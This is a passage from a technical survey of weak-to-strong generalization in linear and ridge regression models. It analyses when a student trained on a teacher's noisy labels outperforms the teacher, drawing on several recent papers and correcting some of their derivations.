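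The teacher's systematic errors do affect the student, but only slightly. The teacher's score consists mostly of contamination, spread over its low-variance features. Together, those features predict the weak labels well, and the student gives their combination some weight. But this combination has low variance, so it adds only about m/n^p to the student's score on a new input. With 100,000 weak labels in the first setting, this is 0.000025, compared with 0.005 from ordinary random contamination. The student fits the teacher's mistakes mainly through billions of tiny coefficients whose contributions largely cancel on other inputs.

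### Why weak labels needed new tools

The estimates above treat XXᵀ as a multiple of the identity, so a proof has to bound the error of that approximation. This requires bounding products of the form xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where x lists one feature's values over the training examples and y lists the labels. These products are hard to bound because (XXᵀ)⁻¹ depends on the same features that determine x and y, so the three factors are not independent.

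With true labels, only one feature determines y. Removing that feature and the one under study from the matrix leaves a matrix that is independent of both x and y. The Hanson–Wright inequality, a standard bound on how far a product involving x, y and the remaining matrix can stray from its average, then applies. Wu and Sahai (2023) proved a version suited to this kind of problem in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*. All earlier analyses of this type relied on true labels that follow a single feature.

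Weak labels break that assumption even when the true labels satisfy it, because the teacher's rule puts some weight on every one of its features. Wu and Sahai get around this by rotating the coordinates. All favoured features have the same variance, so any rotation among them leaves the covariance unchanged, and the same is true of the low-variance features. After a suitable rotation, the teacher's rule involves only three directions:

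- the feature that decides the true label;
- one direction that combines all the teacher's other favoured features;
- one direction that combines all its low-variance features.

The proof removes these three directions from the matrix and applies the Hanson–Wright inequality to the rest. It then returns to the original matrix using the Woodbury formula, which expresses exactly how an inverse changes when a few directions are added. Showing that this correction is small requires the second upper limit on u.

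### A missing factor in the alignment

One step in the proof does not match the training procedure. To find the alignment ρ, Wu and Sahai scale the teacher's coefficient vector to length 1. The entry for the label-deciding feature is then about n^((1−q_t−r_t)/2), or 0.063 in the first setting. Substituting this value into the ratio for m true labels gives exactly the theorem's boundary.

But the teacher labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features, and the features have different variances. In the first setting, a favoured feature has a standard deviation of about 6.3 and the others have one of about 1, so the alignment is 0.063 × 6.3, or about 0.4. This matches the teacher's own ratio of survival to contamination, as it should, because the weak labels are the teacher's predictions. If the alignment were 0.063, the teacher would be right on only 52% of new inputs, but the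 analysis of true labels gives about 62%.

In general, for a teacher that tends to guessing, the corrected alignment is about n^(τ_t/2), and the boundary becomes

u = 1 − τ_t − min{1 − r, τ_s}.

This is always lower than the theorem's boundary, by p_t − q_t − r_t. It drops from 1.2 to 0.8 in the first setting and from 1.5 to 1.3 in the second. (The correction uses the same order-of-magnitude estimates as the proof, without its detailed error bounds.)

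A higher alignment only helps the student, so the theorem's range of success remains valid, as does the main conclusion that a student can fit nearly random labels and still become accurate. With 100,000 weak labels in the first setting, the correction raises the student's estimated accuracy from about 79% to 96%. However, the theorem's range of failure is too wide. Since u is above 1 by assumption, the first setting has no range of failure below the upper limit. In the second setting, the student should succeed with about 160,000 weak labels instead of a million, which is still more than the 25,000 true labels it would need.

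### Can a model improve on its own labels?

Wu and Sahai conclude from their theorem that a model cannot raise itself from guessing to accuracy with its own labels. Their argument is short. When τ_s is the smaller of the two terms in the minimum, the range of u in which the student succeeds has length

p + 1 − (q + r + q_t + r_t).

If teacher and student have the same exponents, the length of this range equals τ_t. A teacher whose accuracy approaches chance has a negative τ_t, so the range is empty. A teacher with a positive τ_t could train an accurate student, but it is already accurate.

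The conclusion no longer holds once the theorem's boundary is corrected. Suppose both models have the exponents (2, 1.35, 0.25), for which τ is −0.2. The corrected boundary is then 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is below the upper limit of 1.6. Ignoring constants, a model that starts with 10,000 true labels and an accuracy of about 62% could label a million fresh inputs, train again from scratch on its own labels and reach roughly 80%. As n grows, the retrained model's accuracy would tend to 100% for any u between 1.4 and 1.6.

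The improvement comes from the difference in variance between the two kinds of features. A second round of training multiplies each feature's contribution to the score by its variance again, so the favoured features' contributions grow relative to the others. Wu and Sahai cite earlier work on self-distillation, the training of a model on its own predictions, in which repeated training similarly accentuates the directions with large eigenvalues. The improvement requires fresh inputs, because a model retrained on its original inputs and its own predictions for them would interpolate the same labels and arrive at the same coefficients.

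If all the teacher's features have equal variance, the missing factor is 1 and the two boundaries coincide. Self-training then cannot make a guessing model accurate, because it has no favoured direction to amplify.

### Simulations with 50 true labels

Wu and Sahai also tested the theorem on simulated data with n = 50. They trained eight teachers and, for each teacher, trained the student 16 times at every number of weak labels. The exponent u took five values from 1 to 1.3, which gives between 50 and about 160 weak labels. They measured accuracy on 100 fresh inputs and compared the student with a model trained on m true labels with the same features.

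In one setting, the student had the exponents (2, 0.6, 0.6) and the teacher (1.4, 0.9, 0.5), so the student had 2,500 features and the teacher about 240. The theorem's boundary is u = 1.4 − min{0.4, 0.6} = 1.0, so the student should succeed for u between 1.0 and 1.2. In the other setting, the student had (1.5, 0.6, 0.8) and the teacher was unchanged, which moves the boundary to 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7. The theorem covers only values of u below the second upper limit, which is the tighter one here, at (1.5 + 1 + 1.4 − 1.4)/2 = 1.25. The student should therefore fail at every value of u the theorem covers.

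The teacher's accuracy stayed close to chance. In the first setting, the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai report that the theorem's predictions of success or failure were correct in every setting they tried. The model trained on true labels was always the most accurate of the three. There was no sharp jump from chance to perfect accuracy, which is unsurprising with 50 examples. Wu and Sahai also attribute the gradual rise seen in practice to labels that do not follow a single feature direction.

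These simulations are weak evidence for the exact position of the boundary. Two of the five values of u in the first setting, 1.225 and 1.3, are above the range that the theorem covers, and so is 1.3 in the other setting. The teacher's exponents also satisfy p_t = q_t + r_t, so all its features have the same variance. The missing factor makes no difference in that case, so the simulations could not have revealed it.

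Wu and Sahai repeated the experiment with a simpler classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and resembles what the first few steps of gradient descent produce. It was significantly more accurate than the interpolator at these sample sizes. So although the theorem shows that a student can succeed despite fitting every weak label, fitting them all was not the best choice in these simulations.

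### Several labels per input

The result extends to multilabel classification, where each input has k separate yes-or-no labels, such as whether a photograph contains a dog and whether it contains a car. The teacher learns one linear rule per label and the student learns one from each set of weak labels, so the task amounts to k nearly independent two-class problems. Wu and Sahai count an answer as correct only if all k labels are right. The conditions for success are the same as before, even if k grows as a small power of n, because each rule's probability of failure is low enough that the sum over all k rules is still small.

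In a multiclass problem, each input belongs to exactly one of k classes. Ordinary training labels name a single class per input, so most classes have few positive examples. Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, identify this scarcity as the main reason many classes are harder to learn than two. In 2023 Wu and Sahai proved exactly how fast k can grow with n, the number of true labels, before learning fails. For q + r above 1, the error tends to zero if k grows more slowly than both n^(1−r) and n^(τ_s), and to 1 if k grows faster than at least one of them. They interpret the first condition as a limit on the number of parameters, because the model has to learn the weights of n^r favoured features for each of the k classes, and the total must stay below n.

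Weak multilabels avoid the scarcity of positive examples, because each of the k labels is positive for about half the inputs. Wu and Sahai argue, without a full proof, that a student trained on weak multilabels can learn to pick the right class whenever it can learn the multilabel task. It may then succeed where a student trained on the same number of true single-class labels would fail.

For example, suppose the student's exponents are (1.6, 0.8, 0.5) and the teacher's are (1.3, 0.7, 0.5), with n^0.4 classes and n^1.25 inputs for the student. If n = 10,000, there are about 40 classes and 100,000 inputs. The boundary for weak multilabels is at u = 1.2, so the student succeeds at u = 1.25. With the same number of true single-class labels, it could handle only about n^0.25 classes, or 10, so it would fail with 40. Each class has about 2,500 positive examples in the single-class labels and 50,000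 in the weak multilabels. The multilabel format gives the student its advantage, because 40 noisy answers per input can carry more usable information than one correct answer. Wu and Sahai connect this with the common practice of training a student on the teacher's scores for every class instead of only its top choice.

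## Which of the teacher's errors does the student inherit?

A student inherits the teacher's errors in directions where the student's features vary a lot, and suppresses errors in directions where those features vary little. This is why the teacher's mistakes had little effect on new inputs in Wu and Sahai's model. The same mechanism appears in simpler models, where the inherited error has an exact formula.

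### Two errors of the same size

Suppose the student has two features and unlimited weak labels, so sampling noise has no effect. The target has coefficient 1 on the first feature, which has variance 1, and coefficient 0 on the second. The teacher has learned the first coefficient correctly but also puts weight on the second feature, which gives it an excess error of 1.0. The same excess error corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5 if the second feature has variance 4, because 0.5² × 4 = 1, and to a coefficient of 5 if it has variance 0.04, because 5² × 0.04 = 1.

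With s as the variance of the second feature, the shrinkage factor from the first section gives a ridge student an excess error of

(λ_s/(1 + λ_s))² + (s/(s + λ_s))².

The first term is the true signal the student loses, and the second is the teacher's error it keeps. In both cases the sum is smallest at λ_s = √s.

| | Variance 4 | Variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's coefficient on the second feature | 0.5 | 5 |
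| Best penalty λ_s | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fraction of the true coefficient kept | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Fraction of the erroneous coefficient kept | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Student's excess error | 0.89 | 0.056 |

Copying the error in full adds 0.25λ_s to the student's ridge penalty term in the first case and 25λ_s in the second. When the second feature has variance 4, the student can shrink the error only by shrinking the true coefficient even more. At a variance of 9, the best penalty reduces the excess error only to 0.98.

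These are the variances of the student's features, and the same error might lie in a high-variance direction for the teacher and a low-variance one for the student. Low variance protects the student only if there is also a penalty on copying the error, either an explicit one or one created by many small features. With λ_s = 0 and unlimited data, this student would copy both errors in full.

### Errors the teacher cannot avoid

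The teacher's error in this example was arbitrary, but in practice it depends on what the teacher's features can express. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive the inherited error from the features of both models. For each model, they train a linear layer on fixed features by ridge regression with a mean loss.

They split each model's features into two parts. The principal part consists of directions whose variances and correlations with the labels the training sample reflects accurately. The remaining directions are either too small to matter much or so numerous that they act as a built-in ridge penalty, γ. For the student, they define

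P_s = K_s(K_s + (λ_s + γ_s)I)⁻¹,

where K_s is the m × m matrix of inner products between the principal features of its m inputs, divided by m. If a pattern of labels is an eigenvector of K_s with eigenvalue s, P_s multiplies it by s/(s + λ_s + γ_s). This is the shrinkage factor from the two-direction example, with the built-in penalty included. The matrix P_t does the same for the teacher's features on the same inputs.

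Let y be the list of true labels for these inputs. The teacher fails to learn roughly (I − P_t)y, and the student picks up the part of this that its own principal features can express, P_s(I − P_t)y. Xue and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the predictions of the student and the ceiling approaches

‖P_s(I − P_t)y‖²/m.

If the ceiling is nearly perfect, this is also the student's test error. Under the assumptions, sampling noise in the teacher's principal coefficients vanishes as the amount of data grows, so the formula describes only systematic errors.

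In the example of benign overfitting, the label y has variance 1 and is itself the student's main feature. The teacher's main feature is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is unrelated noise of variance 1 and η sets the strength of the signal. Each model also has very many small noise features.

For η = 0.6, the calculation goes as follows:

- The teacher's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is 0.4² from shrinking y and 0.49² from the noise, or 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4.
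- The student can express 0.6y with its main feature. It fits the 0.49ζ in its training labels with its many small features, whose contributions cancel on new inputs.
- On new inputs the student therefore predicts about 0.6y, and its error is 0.4² = 0.16.

In general, the error falls from 1 − η for the teacher to (1 − η)² for the student. The gain is η(1 − η), which is at most 0.25 and is small for a very poor teacher. For example, a teacher with an error of 0.9 produces a student with an error of 0.81.

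The student inherits only the shrinkage of y, so its score always has the correct sign, compared with about 78% of the time for the teacher's score.

The gain depends on what the student's main features leave out, so a more expressive student can gain less. Suppose the student had ζ as a second large feature. It would still be perfect if trained on true labels, but it could now express the teacher's entire error. Trained on weak labels, it would have the same error as the teacher, 0.4.

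Xue and colleagues state general conditions for benign overfitting. The student's small features must be able to fit any labels, its explicit penalty must be much smaller than the built-in penalty, and its ceiling must be nearly perfect. The inherited error must also be below the teacher's error by a fixed amount. This last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so it matters that the example proves all the conditions can hold together. Because the matrix P_s(I − P_t) does not involve the labels, Xue and colleagues also use its size to predict the results of weak-to-strong training in real networks.

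### Errors from noise in the true labels

A teacher whose features are good enough for the task still makes errors if its training labels are noisy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. They assume that the teacher and the student can both represent the target almost exactly, so most of the error is variance.

They also assume that each model's features vary in only a few directions. The number of these directions is the model's intrinsic dimension, d_t for the teacher and d_s for the student. The overlap d_o measures how closely the two sets of directions coincide. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. A shared direction adds 1 to the overlap, a pair of directions at 60° adds 0.25, and a teacher direction at right angles to all the student's directions adds nothing.

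For Gaussian features, ridgeless regression and enough data, the variances are

teacher: σ²d_t/(n − d_t − 1),

student: σ²[d_o + (d_s/m)(d_t − d_o)]/(n − d_t − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the n true labels. The student's bias is at most the teacher's bias plus the error of the best linear rule on the student's features.

The formula treats shared and unshared directions differently because the teacher's errors in them affect the student differently. In a shared direction, a wrong teacher coefficient affects every weak label consistently, just as a true one would, so more weak labels only lead the student to learn the wrong coefficient more precisely. In an unshared direction, the teacher's error is unrelated to any of the student's features and acts like independent label noise. A student that estimates d_s coefficients from m labels picks up only a fraction d_s/m of such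 noise.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of naming a car's make from a photograph. The student relies on the logo and the teacher on the overall design. Noise in the teacher's training labels distorts what the teacher learns about designs, but those distortions are mostly unrelated to the logo.

In their simulations the teacher has 200 directions and the student 100. With 401 true labels, the formulas give:

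| | Overlap 10 | Overlap 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | σ² | σ² |
| Student, 1,000 weak labels | 0.145σ² | 0.505σ² |
| Student, 10,000 weak labels | 0.060σ² | 0.456σ² |
| Student, unlimited weak labels | 0.050σ² | 0.450σ² |
| Student's features, 401 true labels | 0.333σ² | 0.333σ² |

With an overlap of 90, the student beats its teacher but would do better if trained directly on the 401 true labels. Dong and colleagues found the same ordering in their simulations.

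The paper's formula gives the student's error on the m inputs it was trained on. For new inputs, the fraction d_s/m becomes d_s/(m − d_s − 1), which raises the result from 0.145σ² to 0.156σ². The increase is small because this student does not interpolate. Even without a penalty, its 100 directions cannot fit 1,000 arbitrary labels exactly.

The overlap cannot be zero if both models represent the target exactly, because they then share at least the target's direction. At the other extreme, a student that has all the teacher's directions inherits all the teacher's variance. Wu and Sahai's student also has them all, but it gains because of its built-in penalty.

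Real features rarely have exactly zero variance in any direction. For this case, Dong and colleagues analyse ridge regression with a mean loss and replace the overlap with tr(Σ_sΣ_t), where Σ_s and Σ_t are the two models' feature covariances. If the covariances have the same eigenvectors, this is the sum over directions of the student's variance times the teacher's. A direction with variance 1 for the teacher and 0.04 for the student therefore adds 0.04, whereas the ridgeless formula would count it as fully shared. The student's variance is at most

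(σ²/(16λ_tλ_s n)) × [tr(Σ_sΣ_t) + (tr(Σ_sΣ_t) + tr(Σ_s)tr(Σ_t))/m].

More weak labels reduce only the part divided by m. Stronger penalties lower this bound but raise the bound on the bias. When the penalties balance these two bounds and weak labels are plentiful, the bound on the total error falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many true labels. The ridge result is weaker than the ridgeless one because it bounds the student's error without showing that the teacher's is higher, and because its bound on the bias assumes fewer features than true labels, which rules out an overparameterised teacher.

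The experiments support the variance formula better than they support the role of overlap. In the simulations, the target's total variance is about 0.0003, while the label noise has variance 0.01. A model that always predicted zero would beat even a teacher with 5,000 true labels. The simulations therefore confirm how the student suppresses noise but hardly test whether it learns anything useful. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise variance to 0.0004, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher.

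Dong and colleagues also trained linear layers on frozen image networks to estimate people's ages from photographs, and report larger gains for teachers whose features overlap less with the student's. Because the networks have different numbers of features, they compared them through a random matrix, which removes the information about which directions correspond. With ResNet50 as the teacher, the intrinsic dimension is 522 for the teacher and 443 for the student, and the student has 768 features. Two unrelated sets of directions would give an overlap of 443 × 522/768 = 301.1 by this method, and the reported overlap is 301.06. The other teachers' reported overlaps also match this calculation, so the figures reflect the sizes of the representations, not their actual overlap. Another test avoids this problem by adding noise to the training labels. This increased the PGR, as it should if the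 gain comes from suppressing noise.

### Measuring the gain by disagreement

The formulas so far require knowledge of the features. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead bounds the student's error using its disagreement with the teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

All three quantities are mean squared differences over the whole distribution of inputs. The theorem has three conditions. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set must also contain the target. The student must be the teacher's projection onto the set, which is the member closest to the teacher over the whole distribution.

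The proof is short. Write f_t for the teacher's function, f_s for the student's and f* for the target. Moving a small step from f_s towards f* stays inside the set, because the set is convex. This step cannot bring the student closer to the teacher, because f_s is already the closest member. The rate at which the squared distance changes must therefore be zero or positive, which gives

E[(f* − f_s)(f_s − f_t)] ≥ 0.

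Expanding the teacher's error then gives

E(f* − f_t)² = E(f* − f_s)² + E(f_s − f_t)² + 2E[(f* − f_s)(f_s − f_t)].

The last term is at least zero, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the disagreement. Geometrically, the triangle formed by teacher, student and target has an angle of at least 90° at the student. If the student can learn any linear function of its features, the angle is exactly 90° and the teacher's error exceeds the student's by exactly the disagreement.

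The theorem does not determine how large the disagreement will be. If the student can represent the teacher exactly, its closest function is the teacher itself, and both disagreement and gain are zero. The results of Xue and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues help explain where disagreement comes from.

A ridge penalty changes the set onto which the student projects. With unlimited data, a ridge student is the closest function to the teacher among those whose coefficients have a squared norm no larger than the student's own. This set is convex, but it may not contain the target. In the two-direction example with variance 0.04, the student's squared norm is 1.39 and the target's is 1, so the theorem applies. The disagreement of 0.72 guarantees an error of at most 0.28, and the actual error is 0.056. With variance 4, the student's squared norm is 0.22, so the target lies outside the set.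 The disagreement of 0.56 would imply an error of at most 0.44, but the actual error is 0.89.

An interpolating student agrees with its teacher on the training inputs, so its gain can be seen only on new inputs. In the example of Xue and colleagues, the student predicts 0.6y on new inputs and the teacher predicts 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Their disagreement is 0.24, and subtracting it from the teacher's error of 0.4 gives the student's error of 0.16. Dong and colleagues' student does not interpolate. With 1,000 weak labels and an overlap of 10, the teacher's noise makes the student disagree with its training labels by 0.855σ², which equals the reduction in variance on those inputs.

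A student can disagree with the teacher on new inputs without satisfying the inequality. A student that always predicted zero would disagree with the same teacher by 0.6, and the inequality would then imply an error of −0.2, which is impossible. The interpolating student in the example satisfies the inequality because its predictions on new inputs approach those of the projection.

*Quantifying the Gain* includes a finite-sample version of its bound, but this version does not cover interpolation. It adds terms proportional to √ε, where ε is the error of the best function in the student's set, and to (C/m)^(1/4), where C measures the complexity of that set. Ignoring constants, a ratio C/m of 0.0001 still adds 0.1 to the bound. The argument also requires the student's disagreement with the teacher to be similar on training inputs and new inputs, but the interpolating student's disagreement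 is 0 on training inputs and 0.24 on new ones.

### Other losses and non-convex students

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a predicted probability more heavily the less weight it gives to the correct class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to this loss. They use Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function ψ and its tangent:

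D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ψ′(q)(p − q).

With ψ(p) = p², the Bregman divergence is the squared difference (p − q)². Another choice of ψ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a term that does not depend on the prediction. Projections onto convex sets satisfy the same kind of inequality for every Bregman divergence, so the student's cross-entropy on the true labels is lower than the teacher's by at least the KL divergence between their predictions.

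The order of the two models matters, because the KL divergence is not symmetric. If the student gives a class probability 0.5 and the teacher 0.9, the divergence is 0.51 with the student first and 0.37 with the teacher first. The theorem requires the student to minimise the divergence with its own prediction first, while ordinary training puts the teacher's label first.

Convexity is also harder to satisfy, because the average of two logistic functions is generally not a logistic function. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k logistic layers on the student's features. This adds an error term that goes to zero as k grows. In their experiments, the gain followed the disagreement closely with k around 100.

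Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the conditions that the student's set be convex and contain the target. Their inequality concerns averages over the randomness of training as well as over inputs. For squared error it is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + 2√(AB).

Here A is the student's own error, and B is the mean squared difference between the student's prediction and the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. If the student matches this average teacher, B is zero and the extra term disappears. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in an overparameterised ridge regression example once the student is large enough, while the disagreement stays above zero.

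Without the two conditions, the bound can be much looser. In Xue and colleagues' example, the teacher approaches a single fixed rule as its data grow, so the average teacher is the teacher itself. A is 0.16 and B is 0.24, so the extra term is 2√(0.16 × 0.24) = 0.39. The bound becomes 0.4 − 0.24 + 0.39 = 0.55, which is higher than the teacher's error, although the student's actual error is 0.16. The bound is tighter when the errors vary from one teacher to another, as in Dong and colleagues' model. Suppose both models can represent the target exactly, the student has unlimited weak labels, and each teacher direction is either fully shared with the student or at right angles to all the student's directions. The errors in unshared directions then average to zero across teachers, so the student matches the average teacher and the extra term is zero.

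## When does a ridge penalty on the student help, and how strong should it be?

A ridge penalty on the student helps when the teacher's own penalty was too weak. The teacher's coefficients are then too large, and the student improves by shrinking them. If the teacher's penalty was already right or too strong, more shrinkage only adds error. Moniri and Hassani prove this for a teacher and a student with the same features, so the student's features don't suit the target better or filter out the teacher's mistakes, as they did in the previous section.

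In this model, the d features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The true coefficients β are random, with no preferred direction and an expected squared length of 1. The noise in the true labels has variance σ². The teacher fits n true labels and the student fits m weak labels, both by ridge regression with the loss averaged over samples. As d, n and m grow, the ratios γ_t = d/n and γ_s = d/m stay fixed. The student is overparameterised when γ_s is above 1, and has practically unlimited weak labels when γ_s is close to 0.

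Every feature has variance 1, so coefficients b have excess error ‖b − β‖². A model that always predicts zero has excess error 1.

### How the penalty changes the error

Let S be the sample covariance of the student's inputs. The formula for a ridge student from the first section then becomes

b_s = b_t − R b_t, with R = λ_s(S + λ_s I)⁻¹.

Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, the student removes the fraction λ_s/(s + λ_s) of the teacher's coefficient. Expanding the student's excess error gives

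‖b_s − β‖² = ‖b_t − β‖² − 2(b_t − β)ᵀR b_t + b_tᵀR²b_t.

The fresh inputs are independent of the teacher's coefficients and favour no direction. In a large problem, R and R² can therefore give way to their averages over the eigenvalues of S, E[R] and E[R²]. Write A for the teacher's squared norm ‖b_t‖² and B for its overlap with the truth, b_tᵀβ. The student's error minus the teacher's is then

E[R²]A − 2E[R](A − B).

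The student gains when this is negative. For a positive λ_s, that requires A to be larger than B, which means the teacher's coefficient vector is too long. Multiplying it by a constant c would give an excess error of c²A − 2cB + 1, which is lowest at c = B/A.

Moniri and Hassani calculate A, B and the averages of R from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of a large sample covariance matrix. One consequence is

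A − B = (σ²γ_t − λ_t) × E[s/(s + λ_t)²],

where the average is over the eigenvalues s of the teacher's sample covariance. The average is positive, so A exceeds B exactly when λ_t is below σ²γ_t. This is the best penalty for the teacher, in agreement with the formula of Dobriban and Wager in the second section.

The proof uses Gaussian features, but Moniri and Hassani remark that a standard argument would extend the limit to other distributions with the same means and variances. They leave the details to future work.

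### The three regimes

The result depends on the teacher's penalty and on the number of weak labels per feature:

- If λ_t is at least σ²γ_t, no positive λ_s gives a gain.
- If λ_t is below σ²γ_t and γ_s is below 1, every sufficiently small positive λ_s gives a gain.
- If λ_t is below σ²γ_t and γ_s is above 1, a gain is possible only if λ_t is far enough below σ²γ_t. Even then, λ_s may have to lie between a lower and an upper limit.

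When weak labels outnumber features, a small enough penalty removes more error than it adds, because E[R] shrinks in proportion to λ_s and E[R²] in proportion to λ_s² as λ_s approaches 0. For example, a ridgeless teacher with γ_t = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25 has A = 1.25, B = 1 and an excess error of 0.25. With unlimited weak labels, every eigenvalue of S is 1, so the student removes the fraction λ_s/(1 + λ_s) of each coefficient. The best penalty, λ_s = 0.25, lowers the excess error to 0.20. At λ_s = 2/3 the excess error is back to 0.25, and at λ_s = 1, four times the best penalty, it is 0.31.

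When the student is overparameterised, its inputs cover only m of the d directions, so it learns nothing about the teacher's coefficients in the others. With γ_s = 2, R equals 1 in half of all directions however small λ_s is, so shrinking λ_s does not make the resulting error negligible.

By the error formula, a gain requires E[R²]/E[R] to be below 2(A − B)/A. For γ_s above 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a smallest possible ratio of (1 + √(1 − 1/γ_s))/2, at λ_s = γ_s − 1. In terms of the original quantities, some positive penalty gives a gain if and only if

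(λ_t − σ²γ_t)/√((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t) < 1/(1 − 4γ_s + 4√(γ_s² − γ_s)).

For a ridgeless teacher with γ_t = 0.5, the left-hand side is −σ². With γ_s = 2, the right-hand side is −0.745, so the student can improve on the teacher only if the noise variance is above 0.745. At σ² = 0.8, the student improves on the teacher for λ_s between about 0.26 and 3.9, and the best penalty lowers the excess error from 0.80 to 0.755. At σ² = 0.7, no positive penalty helps, although a student with unlimited weak labels could lower the excess error from 0.70 to 0.41.

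As γ_s grows, the right-hand side approaches −1. In that limit, a gain requires a teacher that is worse than always predicting zero.

The condition above differs from the one printed in both the preprint and the published version of Moniri and Hassani's paper, which has ">" in place of "<" and a minus sign before the last square root. The derivation in the published appendix omits a minus sign and a factor of 4. For γ_s = 2 and the same ridgeless teacher, the printed condition would allow a gain only if σ² were below 0.079. This contradicts the paper's error formula, which gives a gain at σ² = 1 (from 1.00 to 0.79) and none at σ² = 0.05.

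The two conditions also differ on which teachers a student can improve on. In one of Moniri and Hassani's simulations, with 500 features, 2,000 true labels, 416 weak labels and a noise variance of 4, the teacher's best penalty is 1. The corrected condition predicts a gain if the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33. The printed condition predicts a gain only if the penalty is between about 0.71 and 1, close to its best value, where there is least to correct. The mistake in the printed condition does not affect the error formula, which Moniri and Hassani found to match their simulations closely.

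### How much of the error the student removes

The table gives excess errors for σ² = 1 and γ_t = 0.5 (two true labels per feature). Each student is trained with the best positive penalty for its number of weak labels.

| Model | Penalty | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless teacher | λ_t = 0 | 1.00 |
| Its student, unlimited weak labels | λ_s = 1 | 0.50 |
| Its student, two weak labels per feature (γ_s = 0.5) | λ_s ≈ 0.8 | 0.57 |
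| Its student, one weak label per two features (γ_s = 2) | λ_s ≈ 1.6 | 0.79 |
| Best-tuned teacher | λ_t = 0.5 | 0.414 |

The ridgeless teacher is no better than a model that always predicts zero. Its coefficients have a squared norm of 2, half of which comes from noise. With unlimited weak labels, the student does best by halving each of the teacher's coefficients.

Even then, the student does worse than a teacher trained with the right penalty. The ridgeless teacher's coefficients are noisiest in directions where its training inputs varied little, and a penalty on the teacher would shrink the coefficients most in those directions. The student's fresh inputs vary equally in all directions, so its penalty shrinks the accurate coefficients as much as the noisy ones.

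A student trained on the teacher's original inputs would not have this problem. If the teacher is ridgeless with γ_t below 1, a ridge student trained on its predictions for those inputs has exactly the same coefficients as ridge regression on the true labels. With λ_s = 0.5, its excess error is therefore 0.414, which is lower than that of a student trained on fresh inputs, even an unlimited number of them.

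With unlimited weak labels, the best λ_s is (A − B)/B. B depends on the true coefficients, so the weak labels alone are not enough to determine it.

The student's penalty matters most when the teacher has almost as many features as examples. For γ_t = 0.9 and σ² = 1, a ridgeless teacher has an excess error of 9. A student trained on unlimited weak labels has an excess error of 2.5 with λ_s = 1 and 0.9 with λ_s = 9. But even the best student is only slightly better than always predicting zero. Moniri and Hassani plot the student's error against γ_t for several fixed penalties and find that it peaks at γ_t = 1, as the ridgeless teacher's does. Both peaks disappear when the teacher is trained with its best penalty.

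These gains come only from correcting the size of the predictions. With unlimited weak labels, the student's coefficients are a multiple of the teacher's, so the two models give every input the same sign. For the ridgeless teacher in the table, both signs are right on 75% of inputs. With fewer weak labels, the student's coefficients also point further from the truth. The cosine of the angle between them and β is the teacher's cosine multiplied by

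E[1 − R]/√E[(1 − R)²],

which is never above 1. With γ_s = 2 and λ_s = 1.6, the factor is 0.66. The student's excess error is lower than the teacher's, at 0.79 against 1.00, but its sign is right on only about 65% of inputs. In this model, a ridge penalty can therefore improve a regression student but never a classifier that uses the sign of the same score. Wu and Sahai's student could improve as a classifier because its features had unequal variances.

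### Why no such student beats the best-tuned teacher

With the best penalty, A equals B, so the change in error is E[R²]A, which cannot be negative. A more general argument explains this result and shows that no other training rule would help.

Suppose that the true coefficients are Gaussian, each with variance 1/d. Their posterior mean given the n true labels then has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate based on those data. Dobriban and Wager note that ridge regression gives this posterior mean when the coefficients are Gaussian. In the units used here, the required penalty is λ_t = σ²γ_t.

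The student's weak labels contain no new evidence about β, because they depend only on the teacher's coefficients, which come from the n true labels, and on fresh inputs unrelated to β. The student's coefficients are therefore another estimate based on the same evidence, so their expected error cannot be lower than the posterior mean's. This holds whether the student uses ridge regression, early stopping or a neural network. It also holds for features with unequal variances, provided that β is equally likely to point in any direction.

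If the coefficients or the noise are not Gaussian but have the same means and variances, the tuned teacher is still the best among rules that are linear in the true labels. A ridge student of a ridge teacher is such a rule, so it can beat a well-tuned teacher only by using information about the target that was not available to the teacher, such as which directions matter.

### When the student should enlarge the coefficients

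Moniri and Hassani state that a student can never outperform a teacher whose penalty is too strong, but their proof assumes that the student's penalty λ_s is not negative. Such a teacher's coefficients are too small, and a student with a negative penalty enlarges them.

In the table's setting but with λ_t = 2, four times the best value, A is 0.159, B is 0.298 and the teacher's excess error is 0.562. With unlimited weak labels, the best λ_s is about −0.47. The student then multiplies each of the teacher's coefficients by about 1.88, which lowers the excess error to 0.438. This is still above 0.414, as it must be by the posterior-mean argument.

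How negative the penalty can be depends on the number of weak labels per feature. The penalty λ_s must stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of S, or the student's loss no longer has a unique minimum. In a large problem with γ_s below 1, that eigenvalue is close to (1 − √γ_s)². A penalty of −0.47 is possible only with at least ten weak labels per feature. With two per feature, λ_s has to stay above about −0.086. A small negative penalty still gives some gain. For λ_s near zero, the error changes by about −2E[R](A − B), and both E[R] and A − B are negative, so the error falls.

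### Self-distillation in ridge regression

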